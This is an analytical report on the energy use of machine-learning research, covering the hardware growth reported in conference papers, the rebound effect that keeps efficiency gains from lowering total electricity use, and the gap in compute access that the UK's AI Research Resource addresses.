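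Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 main-conference papers from 2020 to 2025 at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on natural language processing. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper and checked its performance against 400 hand-labelled papers. The share of papers naming a specific GPU rose from about 30 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2025, and the share giving both the type and the number rose from about 15 to 49 per cent.

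Among papers that gave both, the share using one or two GPUs fell from 49.5 per cent in 2020 to 35.9 per cent in 2025. Papers using a single GPU became less common, and those using three to 16 became more common. Only 11.7 per cent used nine or more GPUs in 2025, and papers using more than 32 stayed rare throughout.

The chips also got faster. Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed to get each paper's hardware capacity, and the median rose almost 14-fold in five years. Power rose less because newer chips were more efficient. In 2023, Nvidia's A100 replaced the V100 as the most common chip. According to Wegmeth and colleagues, the A100 is almost 2.5 times as fast and uses 30 per cent more power. If the median paper switched from V100s to A100s, a 14-fold rise in capacity would have needed about seven times the power.

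Even that is only the machine's power draw while it runs. Chen and colleagues took the largest configuration each paper mentioned and had no measure of how long it was used. Four GPUs drawing 400 watts each use 38 kilowatt-hours in a day and about 2,300 in two months, but a paper could describe its hardware the same way in both cases. Faster chips may also have shortened many experiments. The study is strong evidence that ordinary researchers use bigger machines than in 2020, but weaker evidence that the research behind their papers uses several times as much energy.

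### Energy and experiments in recommender-systems research

Wegmeth and colleagues measured energy directly in a smaller field, recommender systems. They read the 32 full papers from the 2013 ACM Conference on Recommender Systems (RecSys) and the 47 from 2023 to find out what a typical experiment looked like. Then they ran 23 of the most common models on 13 datasets, with the computers plugged into a meter that recorded their power draw every half-second.

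Training and testing one model once on one dataset used 0.45 kilowatt-hours on average with the models and data typical of 2023. Deep-learning models, which use many-layered neural networks, averaged 0.68 kilowatt-hours, while traditional methods averaged 0.09. One deep-learning model used 0.005 kilowatt-hours on a small music dataset and 6.6 on a large set of business reviews.

Wegmeth and colleagues found that emissions per run rose 42-fold between 2013 and 2023, from 7 grams for a traditional model on 2013 data and hardware to 295 grams for a deep-learning model on 2023 data and hardware. They sometimes describe this as the increase per paper, but the figures are for single runs. Since the average carbon intensity of the world's electricity fell over the decade, the energy per run must have risen slightly more, about 47-fold. In another comparison in the same study, the average energy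 per run for models that produce ranked lists of suggestions rose only about fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.51 kilowatt-hours. The size of the increase clearly depends on which runs count as typical of 2013.

The papers also give some of the only evidence on how many experiments researchers run. The average paper used 2.19 datasets in 2013 and 2.85 in 2023, while the share of papers whose authors tuned their models' settings rose from 38 to 72 per cent. Tuning multiplies the number of runs because most authors use a grid search, which tries every combination of settings from a list. Wegmeth and colleagues took 16 combinations per model as typical of 2023. If tuned papers used 16 in both years and the rest used one, the average paper ran about 2.3 times as many experiments per model in 2023 as in 2013. In 2024 the average fell to 2.81 datasets, and the share of papers reporting tuning fell to 62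 per cent.

### The number of papers

RecSys accepted 32 full papers in 2013, 47 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The number grew by an average of less than 6 per cent a year over the whole period, and by 23 per cent in the last year.

The natural language processing conferences seem to have grown faster. Of the papers that gave both the type and number of GPUs, about 3,200 appeared in 2024 and 2025. At most about 49 per cent of papers in those years gave both, so the three conferences must have published around 6,500 papers or more in the two years, which leaves at most 7,500 or so for 2020 to 2023. The average therefore rose from under 1,900 papers a year in the earlier period to over 3,200 in the later one, or about 20 per cent growth a year. Some of the increase comes from NAACL, which met in both of the later years but in only two of the earlier four.

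Counts of accepted papers leave out a lot of work, including work that is never published anywhere. RecSys rejected more than four-fifths of its 269 full-paper submissions in 2023, and the research behind those papers also used electricity. But researchers often send a rejected paper to another conference with most of its experiments unchanged, so adding up submissions across conferences would count those experiments two or three times.

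Between 2013 and 2023, the number of papers accepted at RecSys rose about 1.5-fold, the number of experiments per paper perhaps 2.3-fold, and the energy per experiment between 5- and 47-fold. The total energy behind accepted papers therefore rose roughly 17- to 160-fold, assuming that unreported trial work stayed in proportion. Even at the low end, energy per experiment contributed more than the other two factors combined. That may not hold in fields that adopted deep learning earlier, and it may not have held since 2023.

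### What one conference uses

Wegmeth and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to all of RecSys 2023. A typical paper compared seven models on three datasets with 16 settings each, which makes 336 runs. At 0.45 kilowatt-hours per run, that is 151.2 kilowatt-hours per paper.

The figure of 151.2 kilowatt-hours per paper covers one complete pass through the experiments, with no bugs, abandoned ideas or repeats. To allow for those, the researchers asked developers of recommender-systems software and other practitioners how much energy a whole paper uses compared with a single pass. Answers ranged from 5 to 300 times, with a median of 40. Multiplying by 40 gives 6,048 kilowatt-hours per paper. For all 269 submissions, the total is 1.63 gigawatt-hours, or 782.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the 2023 world average of 481 grams per kilowatt-hour.

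The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Energy (GWh) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1.63 | 783 |
| Only the 47 accepted papers | 0.28 | 137 |
| 28% of papers try one setting instead of 16 | 1.20 | 577 |
| All seven models use deep learning | 2.46 | 1,183 |
| Whole paper uses 5 times a single pass | 0.20 | 98 |
| Whole paper uses 300 times a single pass | 12.2 | 5,869 |
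| One paper in ten uses 300 times, the rest 40 | 2.68 | 1,291 |
| Computers in a building with a PUE of 1.5 | 2.44 | 1,174 |

The estimate depends far more on the choice of multiplier than on anything the researchers measured. Energy use varied by only 3.5 per cent on average when they repeated runs, whereas the multipliers given in interviews differ by a factor of 60. The lowest estimate, which counts only accepted papers at 5 times a single pass, is 0.036 gigawatt-hours. Counting all submissions at 300 times a single pass, with a PUE of 1.5, gives 18.3 gigawatt-hours, about 500 times as much.

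The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, because a whole conference averages out differences between projects. The original estimate uses the median multiplier, but the total depends on the mean, which is higher than the median when a few projects use far more compute than the rest. If one paper in ten needed 300 times the compute of a single pass and the others needed 40 times, the conference would use 65 per cent more than the original estimate. But a multiplier of 40 is high compared with the logged projects. Moshi used about seven times the compute behind its published results, though small experiments take less compute to repeat and so probably have higher multipliers. The interviewees were also estimating from memory.

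The estimate is probably too low for two other reasons. It leaves out the manufacture of the computers, and it leaves out transformers, the neural-network design behind most language models, which usually take more compute than the models Wegmeth and colleagues tested. Transformers appeared in 45 per cent of accepted papers in 2023 and 55 per cent in 2024. The choice of hardware could raise or lower the estimate, since the same experiments used about a tenth as much energy on an Apple laptop as on a workstation with an Nvidia GPU, though they took longer and some of the models would not run on the laptop.

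Location matters even more for carbon emissions. The same 1.63 gigawatt-hours would emit about 73 tonnes on the Swedish grid and about 870 on the average Asian grid. None of the accepted papers in 2023 reported where its computers were, so Wegmeth and colleagues had to use the world average.

### What missing energy figures leave unknown

Scaling this estimate up to the whole field would add more guesswork, because the typical recommender-systems paper is a poor guide to papers on robotics or language agents. There is little other data to use instead. Chen and colleagues read the hardware passages of 240 papers that reported GPUs and found some sign of consumption, such as running time or the number of runs, in only 92. Since about half of all papers in their study named a GPU, perhaps one in five gave any indication of energy use. These indications took so many forms that the researchers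 could not convert them to GPU-hours without further assumptions.

A growing number of papers also use models that run on someone else's computers. A paper whose experiments only query a commercial language model may report no hardware, although each answer takes GPU time in the provider's data centre. Counting such a paper as using no compute would be wrong, but few outsiders know enough about the provider's machines to estimate the real amount.

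Developers who voluntarily report emissions may also be unrepresentative. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, gives them a standard place to state emissions. Agarwal and Chakraborti (2025), in *The Hidden AI Race*, collected these statements for models first posted between 2019 and mid-2024 and found that many lacked required information. Among the rest, university projects had higher reported emissions than company projects. Given the scale of the largest companies' training runs, this difference more likely reflects which developers report their emissions.

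The available evidence supports a growth rate for the largest models and shows a rise in the hardware behind ordinary papers. We can't yet reliably estimate the electricity used by all published research, or ordinary papers' share of it. Operators of shared university and national computers could fill part of this gap with the GPU-hour records they already keep.

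## Why more efficient computing has not lowered the total

Chips do more work per kilowatt-hour every year, data centres use less electricity on cooling, and new algorithms reach the same result with less computation. Each of these improvements would cut machine learning's electricity use if researchers and companies kept running the same experiments. Yet the energy used by the final training runs of the largest models has grown three- to fourfold each year. One explanation is that demand for computing would have grown even without these improvements. Another is the rebound effect, in which efficiency itself adds to demand because people do more of something when it becomes cheaper.

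### Measuring the rebound effect

William Stanley Jevons, a British economist, described the effect in 1865. He observed that more efficient steam engines had raised coal consumption, because they made coal worth burning for more purposes. Economists now measure the effect by comparing two savings:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The expected saving is the energy that would be saved if people kept using the same amount of the service. If a laboratory trains 100 models a year at 10 kilowatt-hours each, or 1,000 in all, and a better program halves the energy per run, the expected saving is 500 kilowatt-hours a year. The table shows what happens if the lower energy use per run leads the laboratory to train more models.

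| Runs per year | Energy per run (kWh) | Total (kWh) | Actual saving (kWh) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| 150 | 5 | 750 | 250 | 50% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 300 | 5 | 1,500 | −500 | 200% |

If a laboratory halves the energy used per run but does 1.5 times as many runs, it loses half of the expected saving. If it does three times as many, its total energy use rises by half. Economists call the share of the expected saving lost to extra use the "rebound", and a rebound above 100 per cent "backfire" or the Jevons paradox.

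These percentages are correct only if the better program caused the extra runs. Suppose the laboratory had hired more students and would have trained 150 models anyway. It would have used 1,500 kilowatt-hours with the old program and uses 750 with the new one, so the improvement saves the full half and the rebound is zero. If the laboratory would have trained 120 models anyway and the better program led it to train the other 30, the rebound is 25 per cent. The laboratory uses 750 kilowatt-hours in all of these cases, so the rebound cannot be calculated from its electricity use alone.

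Rebound is direct when a more efficient laboratory trains more models, and indirect when it spends the money it saved on something else that uses energy, such as flights. Some studies estimate both together for a whole economy. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector became 5 per cent more energy-efficient, with a rebound of 30 per cent in the short run and 50 per cent in the long run. It also cites Guerra and Sancho's 2010 estimate of 87 per cent for Spain. These figures cover all uses of energy, and computing may respond differently.

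### The forecast that training emissions would fall

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) made the best-known case for optimism. It came largely from the Google group that had corrected the 2019 estimate for architecture search. The paper recommended four practices. Choosing an efficient model design cuts computation 5- to 10-fold, and using chips built for machine learning increases the work done per watt 2- to 5-fold. Moving from a local machine room to a large cloud data centre cuts energy use by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and choosing a site with clean electricity cuts emissions another 5- to 10-fold. Multiplying the upper ends gives savings of 100-fold in energy and 1,000-fold in carbon.

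"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" uses as its main baseline a Transformer trained in 2017 on a graphics chip in an average data centre. By 2021 a newer model design matched its quality and trained 4.2 times as fast. Google's own chips reduced energy use by a further factor of 13.7, and a Google data centre by another 1.4. Together these changes cut energy use 83-fold. Training in Iowa, where Google counted 93 per cent of its electricity supply as carbon-free, brought the cut in emissions to 747-fold.

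Patterson and colleagues also compared two large language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours to train in 2020. Google's GLaM, trained 18 months later, took 456 megawatt-hours and scored higher. It has seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but activates only about 8 per cent of them for each token. The researchers noted that GLaM would have needed half as much energy if its developers had stopped at GPT-3's quality. By that reckoning, Google used about a fifth of the possible saving to get a better model, which looks like a modest rebound.

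Patterson and colleagues drew their broadest evidence from Google. They estimated how much energy all of the company's machine learning used, from research to products, during one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time it was 10 to 15 per cent of Google's total energy use, although machine learning accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of the company's arithmetic operations. Training used about two-fifths of the machine-learning energy, and running finished models used the rest. The paper also cited Masanet and colleagues, who found that the world's data centres used only 6 per cent more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, while their computing capacity grew by 550 per cent. Patterson and colleagues predicted that if the whole field adopted the four practices, the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before 2030.

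Patterson and colleagues found that machine learning's energy use was rising about as fast as the rest of Google's, so its share of the total held steady while the amount grew. They suggested that budget limits as well as better technology had kept that growth in check. In *Sustainable Computing* (2022), Bashir, Irwin and colleagues express energy use as demand divided by efficiency, so the total falls only when efficiency grows faster than demand. Efficiency did not outpace demand even in the favourable years from 2010 to 2018. But they calculated that computing's emissions may still have fallen by about 1.6 per cent a year over that period because electricity became cleaner.

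Bashir and colleagues also pointed out that some of the improvement can happen only once. Moving work from small, inefficient machine rooms to very large data centres saves a great deal of energy, but yields no further gains once the move is complete. Google has little left to gain from better buildings. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) gives an overhead figure equivalent to a PUE of 1.09, so removing all of the overhead would save only about 8 per cent of the energy its data centres use.

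### Electricity use since the forecast

Google is a useful test because it followed most of its own researchers' advice. Patterson and colleagues put its 2020 energy use at 15.4 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on its parent company, Alphabet, gives 44 terawatt-hours for 2025, nearly three times as much. If machine learning's share had stayed the same, its energy use would also have nearly tripled. The share has probably risen, because AI drove much of the growth. According to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), Google's data centres used 42 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than double their 2022 level.

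Growth in Google's electricity use has sped up even as its computing has become more efficient. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a Google white paper (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), reports that in 2024 the company's data centres delivered over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier. It also reports that the energy used for a median text question to Google's Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in a year, from 7.91 to 0.24 watt-hours. Yet Google's data-centre electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2023, 27 per cent in 2024 and 38 per cent in 2025. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) puts the company's electricity demand in 2025 at roughly 3.5 times its 2019 level. Together, these figures suggest that Google did around 15 times as much computing in 2024 as in 2019.

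Brandt reports that Google's operational emissions fell by 2 per cent in 2025, after counting its purchases of clean electricity, but that its supply-chain emissions rose by 25 per cent. Axios puts the overall rise in emissions at 18 per cent and attributes it largely to the manufacture of AI hardware. Patterson and colleagues had left manufacturing out of their analysis, but warned that it was probably a bigger climate problem than the electricity used for machine learning.

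According to the International Energy Agency's summary *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres worldwide used 17 per cent more electricity that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3 per cent. Enlit World, an energy trade publication, reports from the same study that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more, even though the energy needed per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If both figures covered the same work, a tenfold fall in energy per task would mean that the number of equivalent tasks rose about 15-fold in one year.

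None of this strictly disproves the forecast, which covered only training and set its deadline at 2030. Nobody has measured the total emissions of training across the field. The forecast also depended on everyone adopting the four practices, and adoption has been uneven. Large developers now routinely use specialised chips and efficient buildings, but many do not choose the cleanest sites. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that xAI powers its Colossus supercomputer mainly with methane turbines. Even at Google, carbon-free sources supplied an average of 65 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2025, compared with 93 per cent in the Iowa example. The energy used by the largest training runs has kept multiplying, and its growth would have to slow sharply for emissions to plateau before 2030.

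### The case that efficiency drives demand

Morand and colleagues estimated the training energy of individual models and found that it was rising exponentially. They then compared each model's training energy with the efficiency of the chips used, in operations per second per watt. Models trained on more efficient chips took more energy to train, while energy per parameter stayed roughly constant across models of different sizes. They concluded that developers had mostly used efficiency gains to run larger training jobs, and called the pattern consistent with a rebound effect.

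The carbon footprint of training rose even in a simulation where the carbon intensity of every model's electricity fell by 25 per cent a year from 2019, making it about 82 per cent lower by 2025. Whatever causes the growth in energy use, if it triples in a year while electricity becomes 25 per cent cleaner, emissions more than double.

The link between efficient chips and high energy use is weaker evidence, because later models both use newer chips and are larger. Chip efficiency and energy use would therefore rise together even if better chips had no influence on model size. Morand and colleagues measured software efficiency by the number of training operations per parameter and found no improvement. But developers may train each parameter for longer to get a better model, so this measure can stay flat while algorithms become much more efficient at reaching a given level of performance.

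*Efficiency is Not Enough* (Wright, Igel and colleagues, 2023) describes how a rebound could arise within one project. A researcher improves a model so that it trains on one GPU instead of two, in half the time, which cuts the GPU-hours per run to a quarter. The researcher then uses the freed time to train for longer, on more data, and to try more hyperparameter settings, and ends up using more energy than before. The search has to grow more than fourfold to use more energy, which can easily happen with a grid search. Suppose the researcher had planned to try 20 settings at 20 GPU-hours each, or 400 in all. Adding a hyperparameter with five possible values raises the number of settings to 100, which take 500 GPU-hours even at 5 each. The paper offers the case as a plausible example that practitioners may recognise, and has no data on how often it happens.

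A company's own account is somewhat stronger evidence, because its staff know why they ran the extra work. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, cites a 2022 paper from Meta, where total electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains. Meta's researchers attributed the rise to new uses of AI that the gains made possible, but they did not measure how much those uses would have grown without the gains.

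Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, present DeepSeek as a clear case of rebound. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million GPU-hours, against 30.8 million for Meta's comparable Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. The two laboratories used different Nvidia chips, so the gap in energy may differ from the gap in GPU-hours. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues argue that the lower cost led to a rebound because DeepSeek's popularity rose by 2,800 per cent after the release and its success spurred other developers to build reasoning models. They cite an estimate that a typical 80-token answer from a reasoning model needs about 800 extra tokens of reasoning. If a model uses 90 per cent less energy per token but produces ten times as many tokens, it saves no energy.

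The arithmetic is right, but the causal claim is doubtful. A surge in popularity does not show that energy use rose, and some of the new users probably switched from models that used more electricity per answer. DeepSeek's efficiency also cannot have started the move to reasoning models, since OpenAI released its first one, o1, in September 2024, some months before DeepSeek released its own. Developers adopted long reasoning because it improved results. Cheaper tokens made it affordable at scale, so efficiency probably contributed, but the DeepSeek case can't show how much.

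Wiesner and colleagues make a more general argument about reasoning models. They say that direct rebound requires a gain in efficiency and demand that rises as cost falls. In the past, demand for computing often reached a limit, because people have only so many hours to watch video and developers who train on human writing eventually run short of it. Reasoning models lack such a limit, because they can generate their own practice problems during reinforcement learning and improve their answers by working longer. They therefore expect developers to reinvest any gain immediately, even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times.

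Evidence from Olmo 3 supports part of this argument, since generating long practice answers took most of the energy used in post-training its reasoning version. But the argument assumes that more computing is always worth its price. If performance improves only with the logarithm of the computation, as it seems to in hyperparameter search, a developer will eventually decide that the next gain isn't worth its cost. Wiesner and colleagues show why demand could absorb very large efficiency gains, but do not measure how much of those gains it has absorbed.

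### Whether efficiency caused the growth

Totals alone cannot show how much electricity efficiency has saved, because they do not show how much demand would have grown without it. From 2010 to 2018, the computing capacity of the world's data centres grew 6.5-fold while their electricity use rose by 6 per cent, so the energy used per unit of capacity fell by about 84 per cent. If demand would have grown just as much without the improvement, the rebound was zero and efficiency prevented a more than sixfold rise in electricity use. If efficiency caused all of the growth, the rebound was 107 per cent and electricity use would have been slightly lower without the improvement.

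Brandt estimates that Google's 2025 carbon footprint would have been five times larger without its efficiency measures and clean-energy purchases. The estimate holds only if Google would have done roughly the same amount of computing on much less efficient machines. The company would almost certainly have done less, because the electricity and hardware would have cost far more, so the true saving is probably smaller than estimated.

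One way to estimate rebound is to measure how strongly customers respond to price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on the energy use of cryptocurrency networks, collects several estimates of this elasticity for rented cloud computers. The table applies them to an improvement that halves both the energy and the price of a unit of computing, in which case use is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity.

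| Estimate | Elasticity | Growth in use | Change in energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of spot and on-demand rental | about 0.5 | 1.4-fold | −29% | 41% |
| Study of several customer groups, lowest average | 0.63 | 1.5-fold | −23% | 55% |
| Same study, highest average | 0.94 | 1.9-fold | −4% | 92% |
| Amazon's early cloud service, 2013 | 1.2 | 2.3-fold | +15% | 130% |

Only the oldest estimate implies backfire, a net increase in energy use. The others still imply that customers' extra use offsets between two-fifths and nine-tenths of the saving. These estimates are only a rough guide to AI research because none covers AI computing specifically, and a large drop in price may create uses that did not exist when the researchers collected their data.

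The size of the rebound also depends on the type of improvement. An algorithm that halves the GPU-hours for a task nearly halves the cost. A chip whose only improvement is lower electricity use cuts the cost by much less, because customers also pay for the hardware and the building. If electricity made up a fifth of the price, halving electricity use would cut the price by 10 per cent. Even at an elasticity of 1.2, the rebound would be only about 13 per cent. In practice, new chips usually also do more work per dollar, so the actual rebound would be larger.

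Many academic researchers have a fixed number of GPUs or a fixed allocation on a shared machine, rather than buying computing by the hour. If those GPUs are always busy, code that runs twice as fast leads to twice as many runs, and electricity use stays about the same. The rebound is then close to 100 per cent, and it can't go much higher unless someone enlarges the allocation. On a cluster that is often idle, faster code may instead leave the GPUs idle for longer, which reduces electricity use.

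Budgets work in a similar way at large companies, but these companies have been raising theirs. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026. Competition between companies, and the expectation that more capable models will earn more money, would have raised spending even without cheaper computing. Efficiency may still have led indirectly to some of the new investment by making AI products cheap enough to sell.

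Better evidence would come from comparing similar groups whose efficiency changed at different times. Universities and national computing centres replace their machines in different years, so researchers could track job counts, GPU-hours and electricity use before and after each upgrade, and compare the changes with those at centres that had not yet upgraded. Any extra growth at the upgraded centres would measure the direct rebound. Researchers could make the same comparison for software, because a new technique often speeds up one kind of model and leaves others unchanged. Queue lengths would also help, since a long queue means that researchers already had more experiments planned than the machine could run.

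Wiesner and colleagues recommend limits on the energy available for computing, or taxes that reflect its environmental cost. A binding limit restrains total energy use whether demand grows because of efficiency or for other reasons, so the cause matters less than the remedy to anyone who needs to act now. Efficiency is still valuable under a limit because researchers can run more experiments on the same amount of electricity.

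## Who has compute for research, and what access programmes provide

Most researchers can run only as many experiments as their budget or place in a queue allows, and those limits differ greatly. The compute divide is the gap in computing resources between large companies and other researchers, and between rich and poor countries. Governments and charities try to narrow it with access programmes, which give researchers computing time, credits for renting machines, or the use of models that someone else runs.

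### The size of the divide

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, coined the term "compute divide" in a study of whether deep learning had changed who gets published. Deep learning took off in 2012, when a network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Ahmed and Wahed analysed 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, using those in other parts of computer science to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences without the rise of deep learning. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

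This is good evidence that deep learning favoured large firms and elite universities. The evidence that computing power was the reason is weaker, because it comes from the wording of papers, which showed that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did. Large firms also had private datasets, and Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom such firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

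Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, identified which of 650 notable models were in the top quarter for training compute in their period. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. They also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. Some of this gap may reflect choice, since academic research covers more varied subjects and often needs less compute. Differences in money and engineering skill were also a large part of it. A large cluster needs dedicated staff, but individuals and small teams do much of the research in universities.

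The largest company machines are now far larger than anything a university can use. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips in one American data centre. That is about 40 times as many as in Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public computer. Most natural language processing papers that report their hardware use eight GPUs or fewer.

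Universities have GPUs, but many are old. Manchester shares a system called Bede with other universities in the north of England. According to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026), demand for the system's newest Nvidia chips exceeds supply, while its V100s, a model from 2017, have spare capacity. The university is urging its researchers to apply to use them. A university's GPU count can therefore overstate what its researchers are able to do.

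The gap between countries extends to publishing. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues counted papers at three leading machine-learning conferences by the income group of the authors' countries, splitting each paper equally among its institutions. At one of these conferences, ICLR, high-income countries accounted for 68 per cent of the 2026 papers that the researchers could classify, upper-middle-income countries for 31 per cent and lower-middle-income countries for 1 per cent. Low-income countries were credited with a fifth of one paper out of nearly 4,700.

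By Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' own counts, the distribution has become less skewed in recent years, although they write that it has become more so. The high-income share at ICLR has fallen from 96 per cent in 2018. Almost all of the difference went to upper-middle-income countries, probably to China, which the World Bank moved into that group in 2010. Lower-middle-income countries, which include India and Nigeria and have more than a third of the world's people, have stayed near 1 per cent. Authorship is only an indirect measure of compute, since it also depends on salaries, doctoral training and travel money. The researchers also could not assign about one ICLR paper in eight to an income group.

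### Four kinds of access

"Access to compute" can mean time on a shared machine, cloud credits, a hosted model or released weights. The electricity involved ranges from a few kilowatt-hours to nearly a million.

A researcher with time on a shared machine can train a model from scratch, change its design and examine any part of it. British awards run from 10,000 to a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. The university's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a project in which researchers at Manchester and University College London used 50,000 GPU-hours to build over 600 models for financial forecasting. The models did better on financial data than general-purpose forecasters.

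*Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (University of Bristol, 2025) describes a 5-megawatt facility with 5,448 chips, or at most 0.92 kilowatts per chip for everything on the site. At that rate, the forecasting project would have used up to 46,000 kilowatt-hours. The smallest award, of 10,000 GPU-hours, would use up to 9,200 kilowatt-hours, about one and a half times the estimate for a typical recommender-systems paper.

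Cloud credits are money that a researcher can spend only with a commercial provider. They give researchers the same freedom to train and modify models, often with a shorter wait and a wider choice of chips. However, a large project can use them up in days. If a GPU costs $2.50 an hour, $10,000 buys 4,000 GPU-hours, which use about 5,000 kilowatt-hours under the Olmo 3 parameters.

A hosted model runs on someone else's computers. Outsiders can send it questions and study the answers, which is enough to test it for errors, bias or dangerous behaviour, but they usually can't see its parameters or retrain it. The owner can also change or withdraw the model, after which nobody can repeat the test. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend structured access, in which a company lets approved outsiders examine a system under agreed conditions without releasing it. Some hosts of open models also let researchers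 read and alter the model's internal calculations remotely. Questioning a hosted model uses little energy. At the 0.24 watt-hours that Google gives for a median question to Gemini, 10,000 questions use 2.4 kilowatt-hours. Long reasoning answers might take 100 times as much, or 240 kilowatt-hours.

Released weights are a trained model's parameters, which anyone can download. A researcher can run the model on local hardware, study its internals and continue its training on new data (fine-tuning). Besiroglu and colleagues traced the effect of Google's 2018 release of its language model BERT. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. But developers often keep the training data private, and the largest models need several GPUs just to load.

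The table compares typical uses of each kind of access.

| Use | GPU-hours | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest British award on a shared machine | 1,000,000 | up to 918,000 |
| Smallest British award on a shared machine | 10,000 | up to 9,200 |
| $10,000 of cloud credits at $2.50 an hour | 4,000 | about 5,000 |
| Fine-tuning a small released model on one GPU for a day | 24 | about 30 |
| 10,000 short questions to a hosted model | – | about 2.4 |

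The figures for hosted and released models leave out the original training, which the developer has already done. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate that the GPUs alone used 21.5 gigawatt-hours to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Every researcher who uses the released weights avoids repeating some of that training.

### The UK's AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and small companies free time on two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, uses Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an H100 GPU. Zenith, in Cambridge, replaced an older machine called Dawn in October 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight AMD GPUs per server but doesn't give the total number of GPUs. In July the government added a call for cloud access to the programme's official page, *AI Research Resource*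 (2026).

Isambard-AI can supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. At 90 per cent use, it could support about 4,300 awards of 10,000 GPU-hours each, or 43 awards of a million. A national machine of this size cannot keep up with a large company's training runs. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model on comparable chips took the equivalent of nearly two-thirds of Isambard-AI's maximum annual supply.

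*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes the programme's baseline evaluation, which the government published in November 2026. The consultancy London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Capacity met demand during the period studied, but by the end the evaluators saw signs that it was becoming a constraint, because the government had also begun to give start-ups computing time through a venture fund called Sovereign AI.

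Demand has since grown. Olson reports that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity, with about three-quarters of its time going to academic research, and that some applicants have asked for ten times the computing time available. Large requests are weak evidence of need when access is free. A survey in May 2026, which is better evidence, found that 87 per cent of users were doing work they could not otherwise have done. These users had an interest in keeping their free access, so the figure may be somewhat high, but it suggests that the programme mostly adds computing instead of moving it from other machines.

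Salmon also covers a forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis, which puts current demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Even current demand would be some 700 times what Isambard-AI can supply, and meeting the 2031 demand would take several times as much electricity as Britain now uses in total. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of the UK's advanced compute demand. That would be around 5 billion hours a year, over 100 times Isambard-AI's maximum, so the 15 per cent and the billions of hours must measure different things. Technopolis's finding on where people get compute is more credible. Almost half of the users surveyed relied on local or private clusters, while national facilities provided just under a third of academic use.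 The national share may be too high, because the survey invitations mainly reached people who already used national machines.

The government plans to expand AIRR to 20 times its 2025 capacity by 2030, and has committed over £1 billion to it. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, a minister said the number of chips had not changed since the launch in July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The power needed depends on when the government buys the new chips. At 2025 efficiency, 20 times Isambard-AI's capacity would need 100 megawatts. If chips keep becoming 40 per cent more efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, equipment bought in 2030 would need about 19 megawatts. The Bristol team has secured about 50 megawatts, ten times its present supply, for a possible successor on a neighbouring site.

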